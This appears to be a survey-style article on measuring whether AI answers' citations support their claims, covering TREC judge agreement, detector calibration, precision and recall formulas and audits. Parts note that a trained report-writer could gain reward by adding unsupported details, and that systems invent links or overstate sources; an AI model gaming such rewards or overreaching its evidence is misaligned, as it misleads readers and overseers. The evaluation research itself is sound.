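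Scores don't always reflect partial support. AutoAIS, for example, gave a partly supported statement a score near zero. A language-model judge that returns only a label has no visible threshold, but its prompt and training still affect how much support each label requires. People also differ in how much support they require.

### People and GPT-4o on the same sentences

Thakur and colleagues compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 submissions to the TREC 2024 track, covering 36 topics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs TREC, trained the human judges, who compared each answer sentence with the first passage it cited. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. On 22 topics, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, which the researchers call post-editing.

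| Condition | Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | People | 2,752 (40.8%) | 1,652 (24.5%) | 2,338 (34.7%) |
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | GPT-4o | 3,110 (46.1%) | 2,421 (35.9%) | 1,211 (18.0%) |
| Post-editing (4,165 pairs) | People | 1,812 (43.5%) | 1,076 (25.8%) | 1,277 (30.7%) |
| Post-editing (4,165 pairs) | GPT-4o | 2,045 (49.1%) | 1,330 (31.9%) | 790 (19.0%) |

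People and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of the pairs in the first condition and 72% in the second. The published figures are enough to work out every combination of labels. Here are the shares for the topics that people judged from scratch:

| People's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

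Most disagreements involve partial support. In 36.6% of all pairs, only one judge chose that label, while in 7.4% one judge chose full support and the other chose none. When GPT-4o called a sentence partly supported, the human judge agreed a third of the time and found no support 42% of the time. The overall kappa calculated from the table is about 0.33.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges, giving the higher label in 30.8% of pairs and the lower one in 13.2%. The humans used "no support" almost twice as often even though their definition of it was narrower, so the wording of the labels doesn't explain the difference.

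How a study treats the middle label therefore affects how far apart the two judges appear. If only full support counts, 59% of the sentences fail by the human labels and 54% by GPT-4o's. If partial support also counts, the failure rates are 35% and 18%.

### Who was right

The researchers randomly sampled 537 of the disagreements, about 15 per topic, and had another person label them from scratch. On the topics without post-editing, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the first human judge in 31%. In the remaining 18%, the independent judge chose the third label.

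GPT-4o labelled roughly 78% of the pairs correctly and the NIST judges 70%, assuming that they were right whenever they agreed with each other and that the independent judge was right about the rest. But the independent judge was a single, lenient person who labelled half of the disputed pairs fully supported. GPT-4o labelled about half of them partly supported, and the NIST judges found no support in 47%. A lenient third judge will tend to side with the more lenient of the first two, so a stricter person might have favoured the NIST judges.

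Llama 3.1 405B, given the same prompt as GPT-4o, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly. Its kappa on the disputed pairs was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the people. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because two language models may make the same mistakes.

Thakur and colleagues also looked at the mistakes made by GPT-4o and by the human judges. GPT-4o sometimes treated related terms as equivalent, such as "police" and "security specialists". It could also overlook the end of a sentence and give the whole sentence full support. Sometimes it chose partial support because the passage had a similar theme, even though the passage supported nothing in the sentence. This probably accounts for some of the 15.1% of pairs that GPT-4o called partly supported and people called unsupported.

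Human judges sometimes missed supporting evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge found no support for an answer's claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Judges also made the opposite mistake, as when one rated a sentence about when Swift started dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the passage didn't back it. The researchers suspect that people in such cases relied on what they already knew.

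Some of the supposed errors are debatable. One sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety. The passage, as the researchers quote it, says this only of John Mayer. The human judge labeled the sentence fully supported, GPT-4o labeled it partially supported, and the researchers sided with the human. But "some partners" is a broader claim than the passage makes, so a strict reader would prefer GPT-4o's label.

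### Agreement after seeing the model's label

The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% could mean that GPT-4o's labels helped people notice things they would have missed, or that people deferred to the model in close cases. The two conditions also covered different topics, so some of the rise may be unrelated to the labels.

The pattern of disagreement fits deference better. Disagreements between neighbouring labels fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.3%, while disagreements between full support and no support stayed about the same, at 7.4% and 7.6%. If the labels had helped people find overlooked statements, there should have been fewer cases in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the human judge's was no support, but their share was 5.9% without the labels and 6.3% with them.

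The independent judge's labels don't show a clear gain in accuracy either. In the post-editing condition, the judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the people who overruled it, by 52% to 37%. If people had overruled GPT-4o only when it was plainly wrong, the judge should usually have agreed with them.

The effect can be strong on other tasks. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Workers who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the distribution of labels. They were no faster, but they felt more confident. The model's measured performance also rose significantly when the researchers scored it against labels made with its help. Choosing themes is more subjective than judging support, so the effect on support labels may be smaller. *Divide,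 Cache, Conquer* (2025) found only a slight drop in agreement when two annotators labelled emotions in text without seeing a model's answers, though they took about 50% longer. That check began with 40 pieces of text.

If GPT-4o was right more often than the annotators, deferring to it may have improved their labels. But the 72% is poor evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy, because its labels influenced the ones they were compared with. A better test would have people label the same sentences with and without help, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a comparison of this kind. Another option is to show annotators the model's answer only after they have made a first judgement, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does for a different labelling task.

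### Similar averages, different verdicts

The next year, a model was again more lenient than human judges. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares NIST's judges with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 17 topics. With half credit for partial support, the top system scored 0.84 with the human judges and 0.95 with the model. A system in the middle of the ranking scored 0.41 with the human judges and 0.68 with the model. The human judges and the model ranked the systems in a similar order, as people and GPT-4o had in 2024. A lenient judge can therefore be good enough for choosing between systems even if it overstates how well their citations support their answers.

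Two judges can give nearly the same average score and still disagree about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 scored answers from a policy chatbot for students from 0 to 2 for how well the retrieved text supported them. The averages were 1.63 for the people and 1.67 for GPT-5.4, but their agreement on single answers was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. GPT-5.4 scored some answers higher than the people did and others lower, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the averages.

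Two smaller studies found disagreement in the same part of the scale as TREC did. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), two experts checked a judge's verdicts on 60 replies from a business support system. The judge matched them in 84% to 91% of cases, depending on the question, and most mismatches were borderline, such as fixes that were partly correct. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 label 57 legal claims. The two models had a kappa of 0.68, and most of their disagreements were by a single step on the scale. Agreement between Gemini and a person was lower, at 0.52 on 35 claims, even after the researchers excluded claims whose cited page either Gemini or the person had marked as unreachable.

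### One set of citations, many failure rates

The share of citations that a study reports as unsupported depends on how much support its judge requires. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. Four open models answered questions about scientific papers in three set-ups, two of them modelled on the research assistants OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five detectors then checked the citations. The most lenient flagged as few as 3% as unsupported, and the strictest flagged between 14% and 18%, depending on the set-up. For the same answers, the strictest detector's rate was three to six times the most lenient detector's.

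The researchers also tested the detectors on 208 human-labeled SciFact claims. Recall here is the share of supported claims a detector accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

| Detector | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore (3B) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, an open-source evaluation tool | 0.30 | 0.96 |
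| DeBERTa, trained for NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Detectors that reject more unsupported claims also reject more supported ones, as happens when a threshold rises. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa also returned continuous scores, which separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well (AUROCs of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90). Much of the difference between these three in the table therefore comes from their usual thresholds, not from how well they rank claims.

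Goo and colleagues conclude that strict detectors report high failure rates largely because they reject good citations. That is plausible, but the figures in the table can't be used to correct the reported rates. On SciFact, DeBERTa rejected 75% of the supported claims and 97% of the unsupported ones. If it had rejected the models' citations at the same rates, it would have flagged at least 75% of them, whatever the mix of good and bad, but it flagged at most 18%. The other four detectors also flagged far fewer citations than they would have at their SciFact error rates, so a detector's error rates on one kind of text may not hold for another.

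Differences in strictness don't explain all of the disagreement. On a sample of 300 citations, the published agreement figures imply that AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o flagged 20 and DeBERTa flagged 53. DeBERTa flagged 9 of AttrScore's 13 and 11 of GPT-4o's 20, as one might expect of a stricter detector. But AttrScore and GPT-4o, which were about equally strict, had only 5 flags in common. Adjusting a threshold would change how many citations each flags without making them flag the same ones. The researchers argue that a majority vote wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, because only human labels can show whether the majority is right.

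Goo and colleagues warn that if a detector checks only the beginning of each passage, the failure rate appears several times higher.

In another audit, most of the gap between judges came from one kind of overreach. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three language-model judges, given the same prompt, compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. The judges found 3.7% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject.

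On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 flagged 18.7% of the claims, Grok 4.1 Fast 6.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 6.0%. GPT-5.2 labelled 60% of its flagged claims "overstated", meaning they exaggerated the certainty or scope of what the video conveyed. Without that category, the three rates would be about 7%, 6% and 6%. The judges largely agreed on how often claims added a detail or contradicted the video, but differed on how much exaggeration to allow.

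Human annotators didn't settle which judge was right. In a sample of 102 claims, one annotator accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged. In a different sample, GPT-5.2 agreed with a second annotator on 94% of the claims, nearly as often as Gemini 3 Flash did.

### Choosing a threshold from known cases

Instead of accepting a detector's usual threshold, Goo and colleagues set one that should catch a chosen share of unsupported citations. They use a method called split conformal calibration, which works with any detector that returns a score:

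1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, and score them with the detector.
2. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that it is acceptable to miss.
3. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the *k*-th score as the threshold, and flag every citation that scores at or below it.

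If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the *n* known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined order. The rule flags it if it takes one of the first *k* places, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). Since *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α), that probability is at least 1 − α. Tied scores can only raise it, because the rule also flags a score equal to the threshold.

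With 99 known cases and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new score can fall in 100 possible positions among the 99: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Ninety of those positions are below the 90th score, so the rule has a 90% chance of catching the new case.

Using *n* + 1 instead of *n* matters most when there are few known cases. With 25 cases, *k* is 24, and the rule caught 92% of new unsupported citations in the researchers' tests, compared with 85% for a threshold at the ordinary 90th percentile of the same scores. With about 200 cases, the difference almost disappeared. With fewer than nine cases and α = 0.1, *k* is larger than *n*, so no *k*th score exists and the only safe choice is to flag everything.

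The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of known cases, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that catches less than 90%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A detector that gave out random scores would meet the 90% target by flagging about 90% of all citations, good and bad, while a better detector would meet it with fewer false alarms.

### Why easy cases break the guarantee

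The method assumes that the known cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. This would hold if they were all drawn at random from the same collection of unsupported citations. The assumption fails if new cases are systematically harder to detect.

Goo and colleagues took their known cases from QASA, a set of questions about research papers. They created 1,375 unsupported pairs by matching answers with other passages from the same paper. These were easy for AttrScore to detect, with an average score of 0.20. Goo and colleagues then applied the resulting thresholds to the 71 unsupported claims from SciFact, whose average score was 0.50.

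| Target | Threshold | QASA pairs caught | SciFact claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

A user who relied on the 90% guarantee would have missed nearly two-thirds of the harder cases. The calculation was correct, but the cases weren't exchangeable. Calibrating a detector on randomly paired claims and passages carries a similar risk to training it on them.

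Catching 90% of the SciFact claims required a threshold of 0.83, which was also the average score of the supported claims in SciFact. At that threshold, the detector flagged about 46% of the models' citations. At the original threshold, it flagged 3% for OpenScholar and 6% for PaperQA2. If 5 citations in 100 were unsupported, and all 5 were as hard to catch as the SciFact claims, the stricter threshold would catch four or five of them, but about 41 of its 46 flags would be false alarms.

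Partly supported claims could be even harder to detect than the 71 SciFact cases, in which the evidence contradicts the claim. The researchers regard those cases as close to the hardest that a detector would meet in practice. But a passage that supports half of a claim contains real evidence for it, so a detector may well score the claim higher than it would if the passage contradicted it. If the claim about glucose and heart attacks scored 0.60, as in the invented example, it would pass the threshold of 0.42 that was supposed to catch 90% of unsupported claims. The study didn't test partly supported claims separately.

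The remedy is to calibrate on cases like those the detector will face, including partly supported ones. Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system being checked and using the unsupported ones to set a new threshold. However, using only flagged citations would make the new threshold too low, because it leaves out unsupported citations that scored too high for the detector to flag. A random sample avoids this bias but needs far more labels. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them means checking about 4,000.

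Someone also has to decide whether partly supported claims count as unsupported, and the guarantee holds only for that person's labels. At TREC, the independent judge agreed with the NIST judges on only about a third of the disputed sentences.

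## Citation precision and recall

Most studies convert a judge's labels for the sentences and citations in an answer into two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support, so an answer that leaves half its sentences uncited has low recall. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help support the statements they are attached to, so an answer that attaches ten loosely related pages to every sentence has low precision. Partial support complicates both scores, because someone has to decide how much credit to give a half-supported sentence and a citation that backs only half a sentence.

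Suppose an AI system writes four sentences about drug X. Source A is the report of the 12-week trial, B is the US regulator's approval notice, C is the Japanese regulator's notice, and D is a news story about the US approval.

| Sentence | Cites | What the citations establish |
|---|---|---|
| In a 12-week trial, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL against placebo. | A | All of it |
| Drug X lowers fasting glucose and reduces heart attacks. | A | The glucose half |
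| Regulators in the United States and Japan have approved it. | B, C, D | All of it together, but only one country each |
| Patients take it once a day. | None | – |

### Three sets of formulas

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, wrote their formulas for human annotators, who compared answers with the web pages they cited:

recall = (statements that their citations, taken together, fully support) / (all statements about the outside world)

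precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement on their own. T_ps counts partly supporting citations only where a statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. In the paper's example, a sentence gives two health benefits of cycling and each cited page mentions one. Both citations count toward T_ps, because a system shouldn't score lower for combining sources.

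The drug X answer has a citation recall of 50% because its citations fully support two of its four sentences, the first and third. Its citation precision is 80% because four of its five citations count. Those four include the three for the approvals. The citation for heart attacks doesn't count because it supports only part of the claim, and no other source supports the rest.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the scores for a benchmark called ALCE. An entailment model, TRUE, takes the place of the annotators. Let φ(premise, statement) be 1 if the model finds that the premise entails the statement, and 0 if not. For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*:

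recall(s) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if it fails to support the statement alone and the other citations can do without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation's precision is 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

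Recall is again 50%, but precision falls to 2/5, or 40%, when each citation is tested by removing it. Without B, the Japanese notice and the news story still cover both countries, and without D, the two notices do, so B and D each count as irrelevant. Only C passes, because no other source mentions Japan. The sentence still needs either B or D for full support.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test wrongly penalises some partly supporting citations. They used it because they knew of no model that could recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Two citations that each support the whole sentence both count, since they didn't intend to penalise redundancy. The benchmark's verdicts matched human annotators' on 85.1% of statements and 77.6% of citations. Annotators agreed with only 66.1% of its verdicts that a citation was irrelevant.

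In the TREC evaluations, the weight w(a, d) of a citation *d* for a sentence *a* is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support.

weighted precision = (sum of the weights) / (number of citations judged)

weighted recall = (sum of the weights) / (number of sentences)

Thakur and colleagues explain that the judges read only the first citation for each sentence, because a sentence could have up to 20 and the budget didn't cover them all. The drug X answer gets 1 for the trial sentence, 0.5 for the heart attack sentence, and 0.5 for the approvals sentence, where the judge sees only the US notice. The scores total 2, so precision is 2/3, or 67%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%.

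All three recalls are 50%, partly by coincidence. TREC gives half credit to two sentences, while the other two schemes accept one of them and reject the other. Without the sentence on approvals, the answer's recall would be 33% under Liu's and ALCE's formulas but still 50% under TREC's.

### How two systems change places

Suppose a second system also writes four sentences, each with one citation. Two of the citations fully support their sentences and the other two give no support. Every formula gives this system 50% on both precision and recall.

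| Formulas | Drug X answer: precision | Rival: precision | Recall of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ALCE | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| TREC | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The rival scores higher on ALCE's precision, but the drug X answer scores higher on the other two precision measures. The choice of recall formula can also reverse a ranking. A system whose sentences are all half-supported has a recall of 0 under Liu's formula and 50% under TREC's. A system with full support for one sentence in four and none for the rest has a recall of 25% under both.

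Two systems can also rank in opposite orders on precision and recall within one scheme. In human judgments on 22 topics at TREC 2024, an entry from the group ldisnu had a weighted precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, while an entry from IITD-IRL scored 0.681 on both. The ldisnu entry ranked fifth of 45 by precision and joint 23rd by recall. It wrote about 13 sentences per answer, compared with fewer than five for the IITD-IRL entry, and the ratio of its two scores implies that roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

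### Partial credit, joint judging and uncited sentences

The all-or-nothing rule is the stricter test for overreach, because a sentence with a single unsupported addition gets no credit. But it makes the score depend on how the answer is divided into sentences. If the drug X system had put glucose and heart attacks in separate sentences, Liu's recall for that passage would rise from 0 to 50% with no change in what the answer claims. Half credit gives 50% either way. However, a weighted recall of 50% could describe an answer in which every sentence is only partly supported, or one in which half the sentences are fully supported and the rest have no support.

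All-or-nothing scoring can penalise careful citation. Suppose the system puts its citation directly after "lowers fasting glucose", the claim it supports, and none after "reduces heart attacks". Liu and colleagues judge citations against whole sentences, so the citation's precision is 0. They acknowledge the limits of working with sentences, but say there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim to use instead.

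Whether citations are judged singly or together matters for any sentence that combines sources. TREC judges only the first citation, so such a sentence can get at most half credit unless that citation supports all of it. Thakur and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o several passages at once but report, without figures, that it judged better with one at a time. Judging only the first citation also weakens precision, which they describe as a penalty for citing too much, because nineteen irrelevant citations after a good one would not lower a system's score. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the same weights and the same restriction for the 2025 track.

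Schemes differ most over sentences with no citation. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempt only things like questions to the user and remarks about the system itself. ALCE counts every sentence, as does TREC, where an uncited sentence lowers recall but does not affect precision. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to decide whether an uncited sentence needs a source. A sentence that only introduces, links or summarises other statements gets a recall of 1.

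Giving full marks to uncited introductions and summaries can inflate the score of a wordy answer. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, of which five are uncited introductions and summaries, two are factual with full support, and three are factual with none. ALCE and TREC give it a recall of 20%. Full marks for the introductions and summaries raise this to 70%. Excluding them gives 40%, which is the share of factual sentences with full support and probably what most readers would expect the score to mean.

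### The 2023 audit of four search engines

Liu and colleagues applied their formulas to four search engines that wrote answers with AI. In February and March 2023, they collected each engine's responses to 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers judged the answers and also rated, on a five-point scale, how helpful and informative each one seemed.

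| Engine | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, the citations fully supported about half of the sentences, and about three-quarters of the citations supported their sentence, alone or in combination with others. YouChat lowers the average recall considerably, and the other three engines average 65%. Recall doesn't measure how often sentences overreach their evidence, because it counts sentences with a partly supporting citation together with those that have a bad citation or none. Recall was lower for essay topics (44.3% on the Oxford questions) than for factual searches (63.4% on Google searches that had a short answer in Wikipedia).

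Citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues conclude that the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. The evidence for that is thin, because the correlation compares only four data points, each an engine's average, and can't show whether an engine's more useful answers have worse citations than its less useful ones.

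Their explanation is more convincing than the correlation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and a page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. But the copied sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately.

Gao and colleagues tested the same weakness deliberately by using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Neither citation score measures whether an answer is useful, so ALCE also reports correctness and fluency.

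### When "precision" rewards relevance

*LongCite* counts a citation as precise if it supports at least some key points of its statement, even if it doesn't support the rest. By that rule, all five citations in the drug X answer are precise, including the one for heart attacks, and precision is 100%. Precision for the same answer therefore ranges from 40% to 100%, depending on how it is defined. *LongCite* scores recall on three levels, as TREC does, but GPT-4o reads all of a sentence's citations together. The drug X answer's recall would be 2.5/4, or 63%.

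Developers have since used the rule to train models. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, with citation quality as part of its reward. A language-model judge reads each claim with the snippets it cites. Under the precision prompt, the judge labels a snippet "relevant" if it supports "some key points of the statement" and "irrelevant" only if the statement is "almost unrelated" to it. These labels can show whether a citation is on topic and supports part of the claim, but not whether the claim goes further than the snippet.

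The recall prompt is lenient too, which makes this matter more. It defines full support as "most information in the statement" coming from the snippet, so a sentence with five supported details and an unsupported claim about heart attacks could pass. Partial support requires more than half of the content to be supported, and "no support" is for statements that are largely unrelated to the snippet or mostly don't match it. The plain sentence about glucose and heart attacks is half-supported, so it fits neither label.

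Suppose the judge settles on partial support. The claim has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, which the reward combines into F1, the harmonic mean that Liu and colleagues also use:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The overreach lowers the claim's F1 by a third. The average F1 over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward, which makes up 20% of the total reward. In a report with 20 claims, one such overreach would lower the total reward by 0.12 × 0.33 / 20, or about 0.002. Half of the total reward depends on whether the report covers a list of expected points, and the prompt for that part doesn't include a check that the report's own citations support them. A model could therefore gain more reward by adding a plausible detail than it would lose by failing to support it. Zhu and colleagues don't test whether their model learned to do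 this.

Even a stricter score becomes less reliable when a system optimises for it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of factual questions, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by human annotators rose about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

A relevance score is useful because a reader checking the sentence about drug X is better off with a link to the glucose trial than with no link. But a system with 90% precision on this measure may have very few citations that support their whole sentence, so "citation relevance" would be a less misleading name for the measure.

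### The objection in *CiteEval*

*CiteEval* argues that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality, even when applied strictly. For example, an answer about Newton's first law could cite a science fiction film script for the concept of inertia. If the script states the concept correctly, recall is perfect, even if the system also retrieved a physics textbook and did not cite it. Precision can be too harsh, giving a partly supporting citation the lowest score even when no better source exists and the link would still help a reader.

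The proposed remedy is to judge citations against everything the system retrieved, along with the question and the rest of the answer. For a benchmark called CiteBench, annotators worked through 1,200 answers by four models in three steps:

1. Decide where each sentence comes from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model's memory. Only sentences that draw on retrieved passages go further.
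2. Edit the citations. Annotators could delete one as misleading, redundant or worse than another source, and add one to supply missing evidence, a better source or extra credibility.
3. Rate the original citations from 1 to 5.

Three annotators judged each answer. They gave 62% of the rated sentences the top mark and 10.3% the lowest. Missing evidence was the most common reason for an edit.

Sentences that mix sourced and remembered content go through all three steps. In the earlier sentence about hubs and switches, no retrieved source supports the remembered half, so the citation can't be improved. *CiteEval* still caps the rating below the maximum, because readers can't verify the whole sentence and the citation may lead them to trust all of it. Removing the citation wouldn't help, since the supported half would then look unsupported too. Annotators can record the remembered half by adding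 a citation numbered 0, which stands for the model's own knowledge.

This handles partial support sensibly, but it misses sentences that come entirely from memory. The scheme marks them "not applicable" and leaves them out of the average, on the grounds that the system had nothing to cite. If the drug X system writes "It reduces heart attacks" as a separate sentence, the claim no longer counts against it. Read literally, the rule applies even if the sentence cites the glucose trial, because annotators don't rate anything they attribute to memory. Liu's formulas would count that sentence as unsupported and its citation as wrong. Only 3.1% of the sentences in CiteBench fell into this category, so the gap can't have affected the published results much, but it is a weakness in a measure of overreach.

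In an automatic version, GPT-4o carries out the same steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations of its scores and the older scores with the human ratings.

| Score | Judge | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteEval*, automatic | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |
| *LongCite* recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| ALCE recall | TRUE | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| ALCE precision | TRUE | – | 0.170 |
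| *LongCite* precision | GPT-4o | – | −0.043 |

The relevance-based precision from *LongCite* has essentially no relation to how people rated the citations in an answer, but its recall matches those ratings fairly well. Unlike ALCE's recall, it uses a stronger judge, gives half credit for partial support and exempts introductions and summaries. Those changes close about three-fifths of the gap between ALCE and *CiteEval* on single statements, so a good part of the improvement doesn't require a new theory of citation.

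*CiteEval* also has an advantage because its prompt contains the rating guidelines and edit types that the annotators used. The older scores are designed to measure support, while the ratings also reflect redundancy and source quality. When the comparison covers only sentences with citations, *CiteEval*'s correlation on single statements falls to 0.469, versus 0.329 for *LongCite* recall and 0.227 for ALCE recall.

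How uncited sentences are scored also changes the ranking of models here. If they count against a system whenever a retrieved source could have supported them, Llama 3 70B comes first with 0.909 and GPT-4o scores 0.898. If they don't count, GPT-4o leads by 0.949 to 0.926.

A larger reversal involves LongCite-8B, a small model that Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained to cite. In their own tests it beat GPT-4o, with a citation F1 of 72.0 against 65.6, but on CiteBench it scored 0.559 against GPT-4o's 0.898. *CiteEval* suggests that *LongCite* inflated the scores of the model's long answers by giving full marks to uncited sentences. That can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-4o also leads by 0.949 to 0.846 when only cited sentences count. The tasks also differ, since *LongCite* tests models on documents thousands of words long, while CiteBench gives them ten short passages.

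### What the simpler scores are good for

If Liu's recall is 51.5%, a reader who checks 100 sentences should find about 51 with full support. A *CiteEval* rating of 4 out of 5 is harder to interpret because it can mean either that a sentence is "mostly supported" or that it has a slightly unnecessary citation, and someone looking for overreach needs to tell those apart.

The simpler scores also need only the answer and the sources it cites. An outside auditor of a commercial search engine usually can't see what else the engine retrieved, so they couldn't compare the film script with the ignored textbook. The simpler scores are cheaper too. Liu and colleagues paid annotators $1 for each answer with citations, while CiteBench cost $31.50 per answer for three independent annotations. The simpler scores also allow some comparison over time. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey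 of the field, found nine studies that had reused ALCE as a benchmark.

When some sentences are only partly supported, the counts at each level of support are more informative than any single average. The drug X answer has two sentences with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. From these counts, a reader can calculate recall under Liu's rule or with half credit for partial support, and can also see that one sentence goes beyond its evidence, which the percentages don't show.

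## What audits of cited AI answers find

Most audits report a single failure rate rather than counts at each level of support. The published rates range from about a tenth of an answer's claims to well over half. The audits tested different AI systems, and they also used different rules for what counts as one claim, which pages count as its evidence, and how to classify a partly supported claim.

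*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. The first is the easiest to automate. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten models and research agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links didn't open. For 3.0% to 13.3% of the links, the Internet Archive also had no record of the page, so the system had probably invented the address. In a second test, three models could check their own links with a small tool, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for each.

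A working link is no evidence of support, though. The half-supported answer about drug X would pass this test.

### Relevant pages that fail the fact check

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested relevance and support as well as links. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. A program paired each sentence with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. Each pair then went through three tests:

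1. Link works: does the page load?
2. Relevant content: is the page about the same topic as the sentence? A language-model judge decides.
3. Fact check: does the page support the sentence's facts, numbers and dates? A language-model judge decides this too.

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
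| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the citations passed the fact check. Nearly 94% of GPT-5.4's pages were on the right topic, but fewer than 48% supported the sentence that cited them. A reader who checked only a page's topic would usually have accepted the citation.

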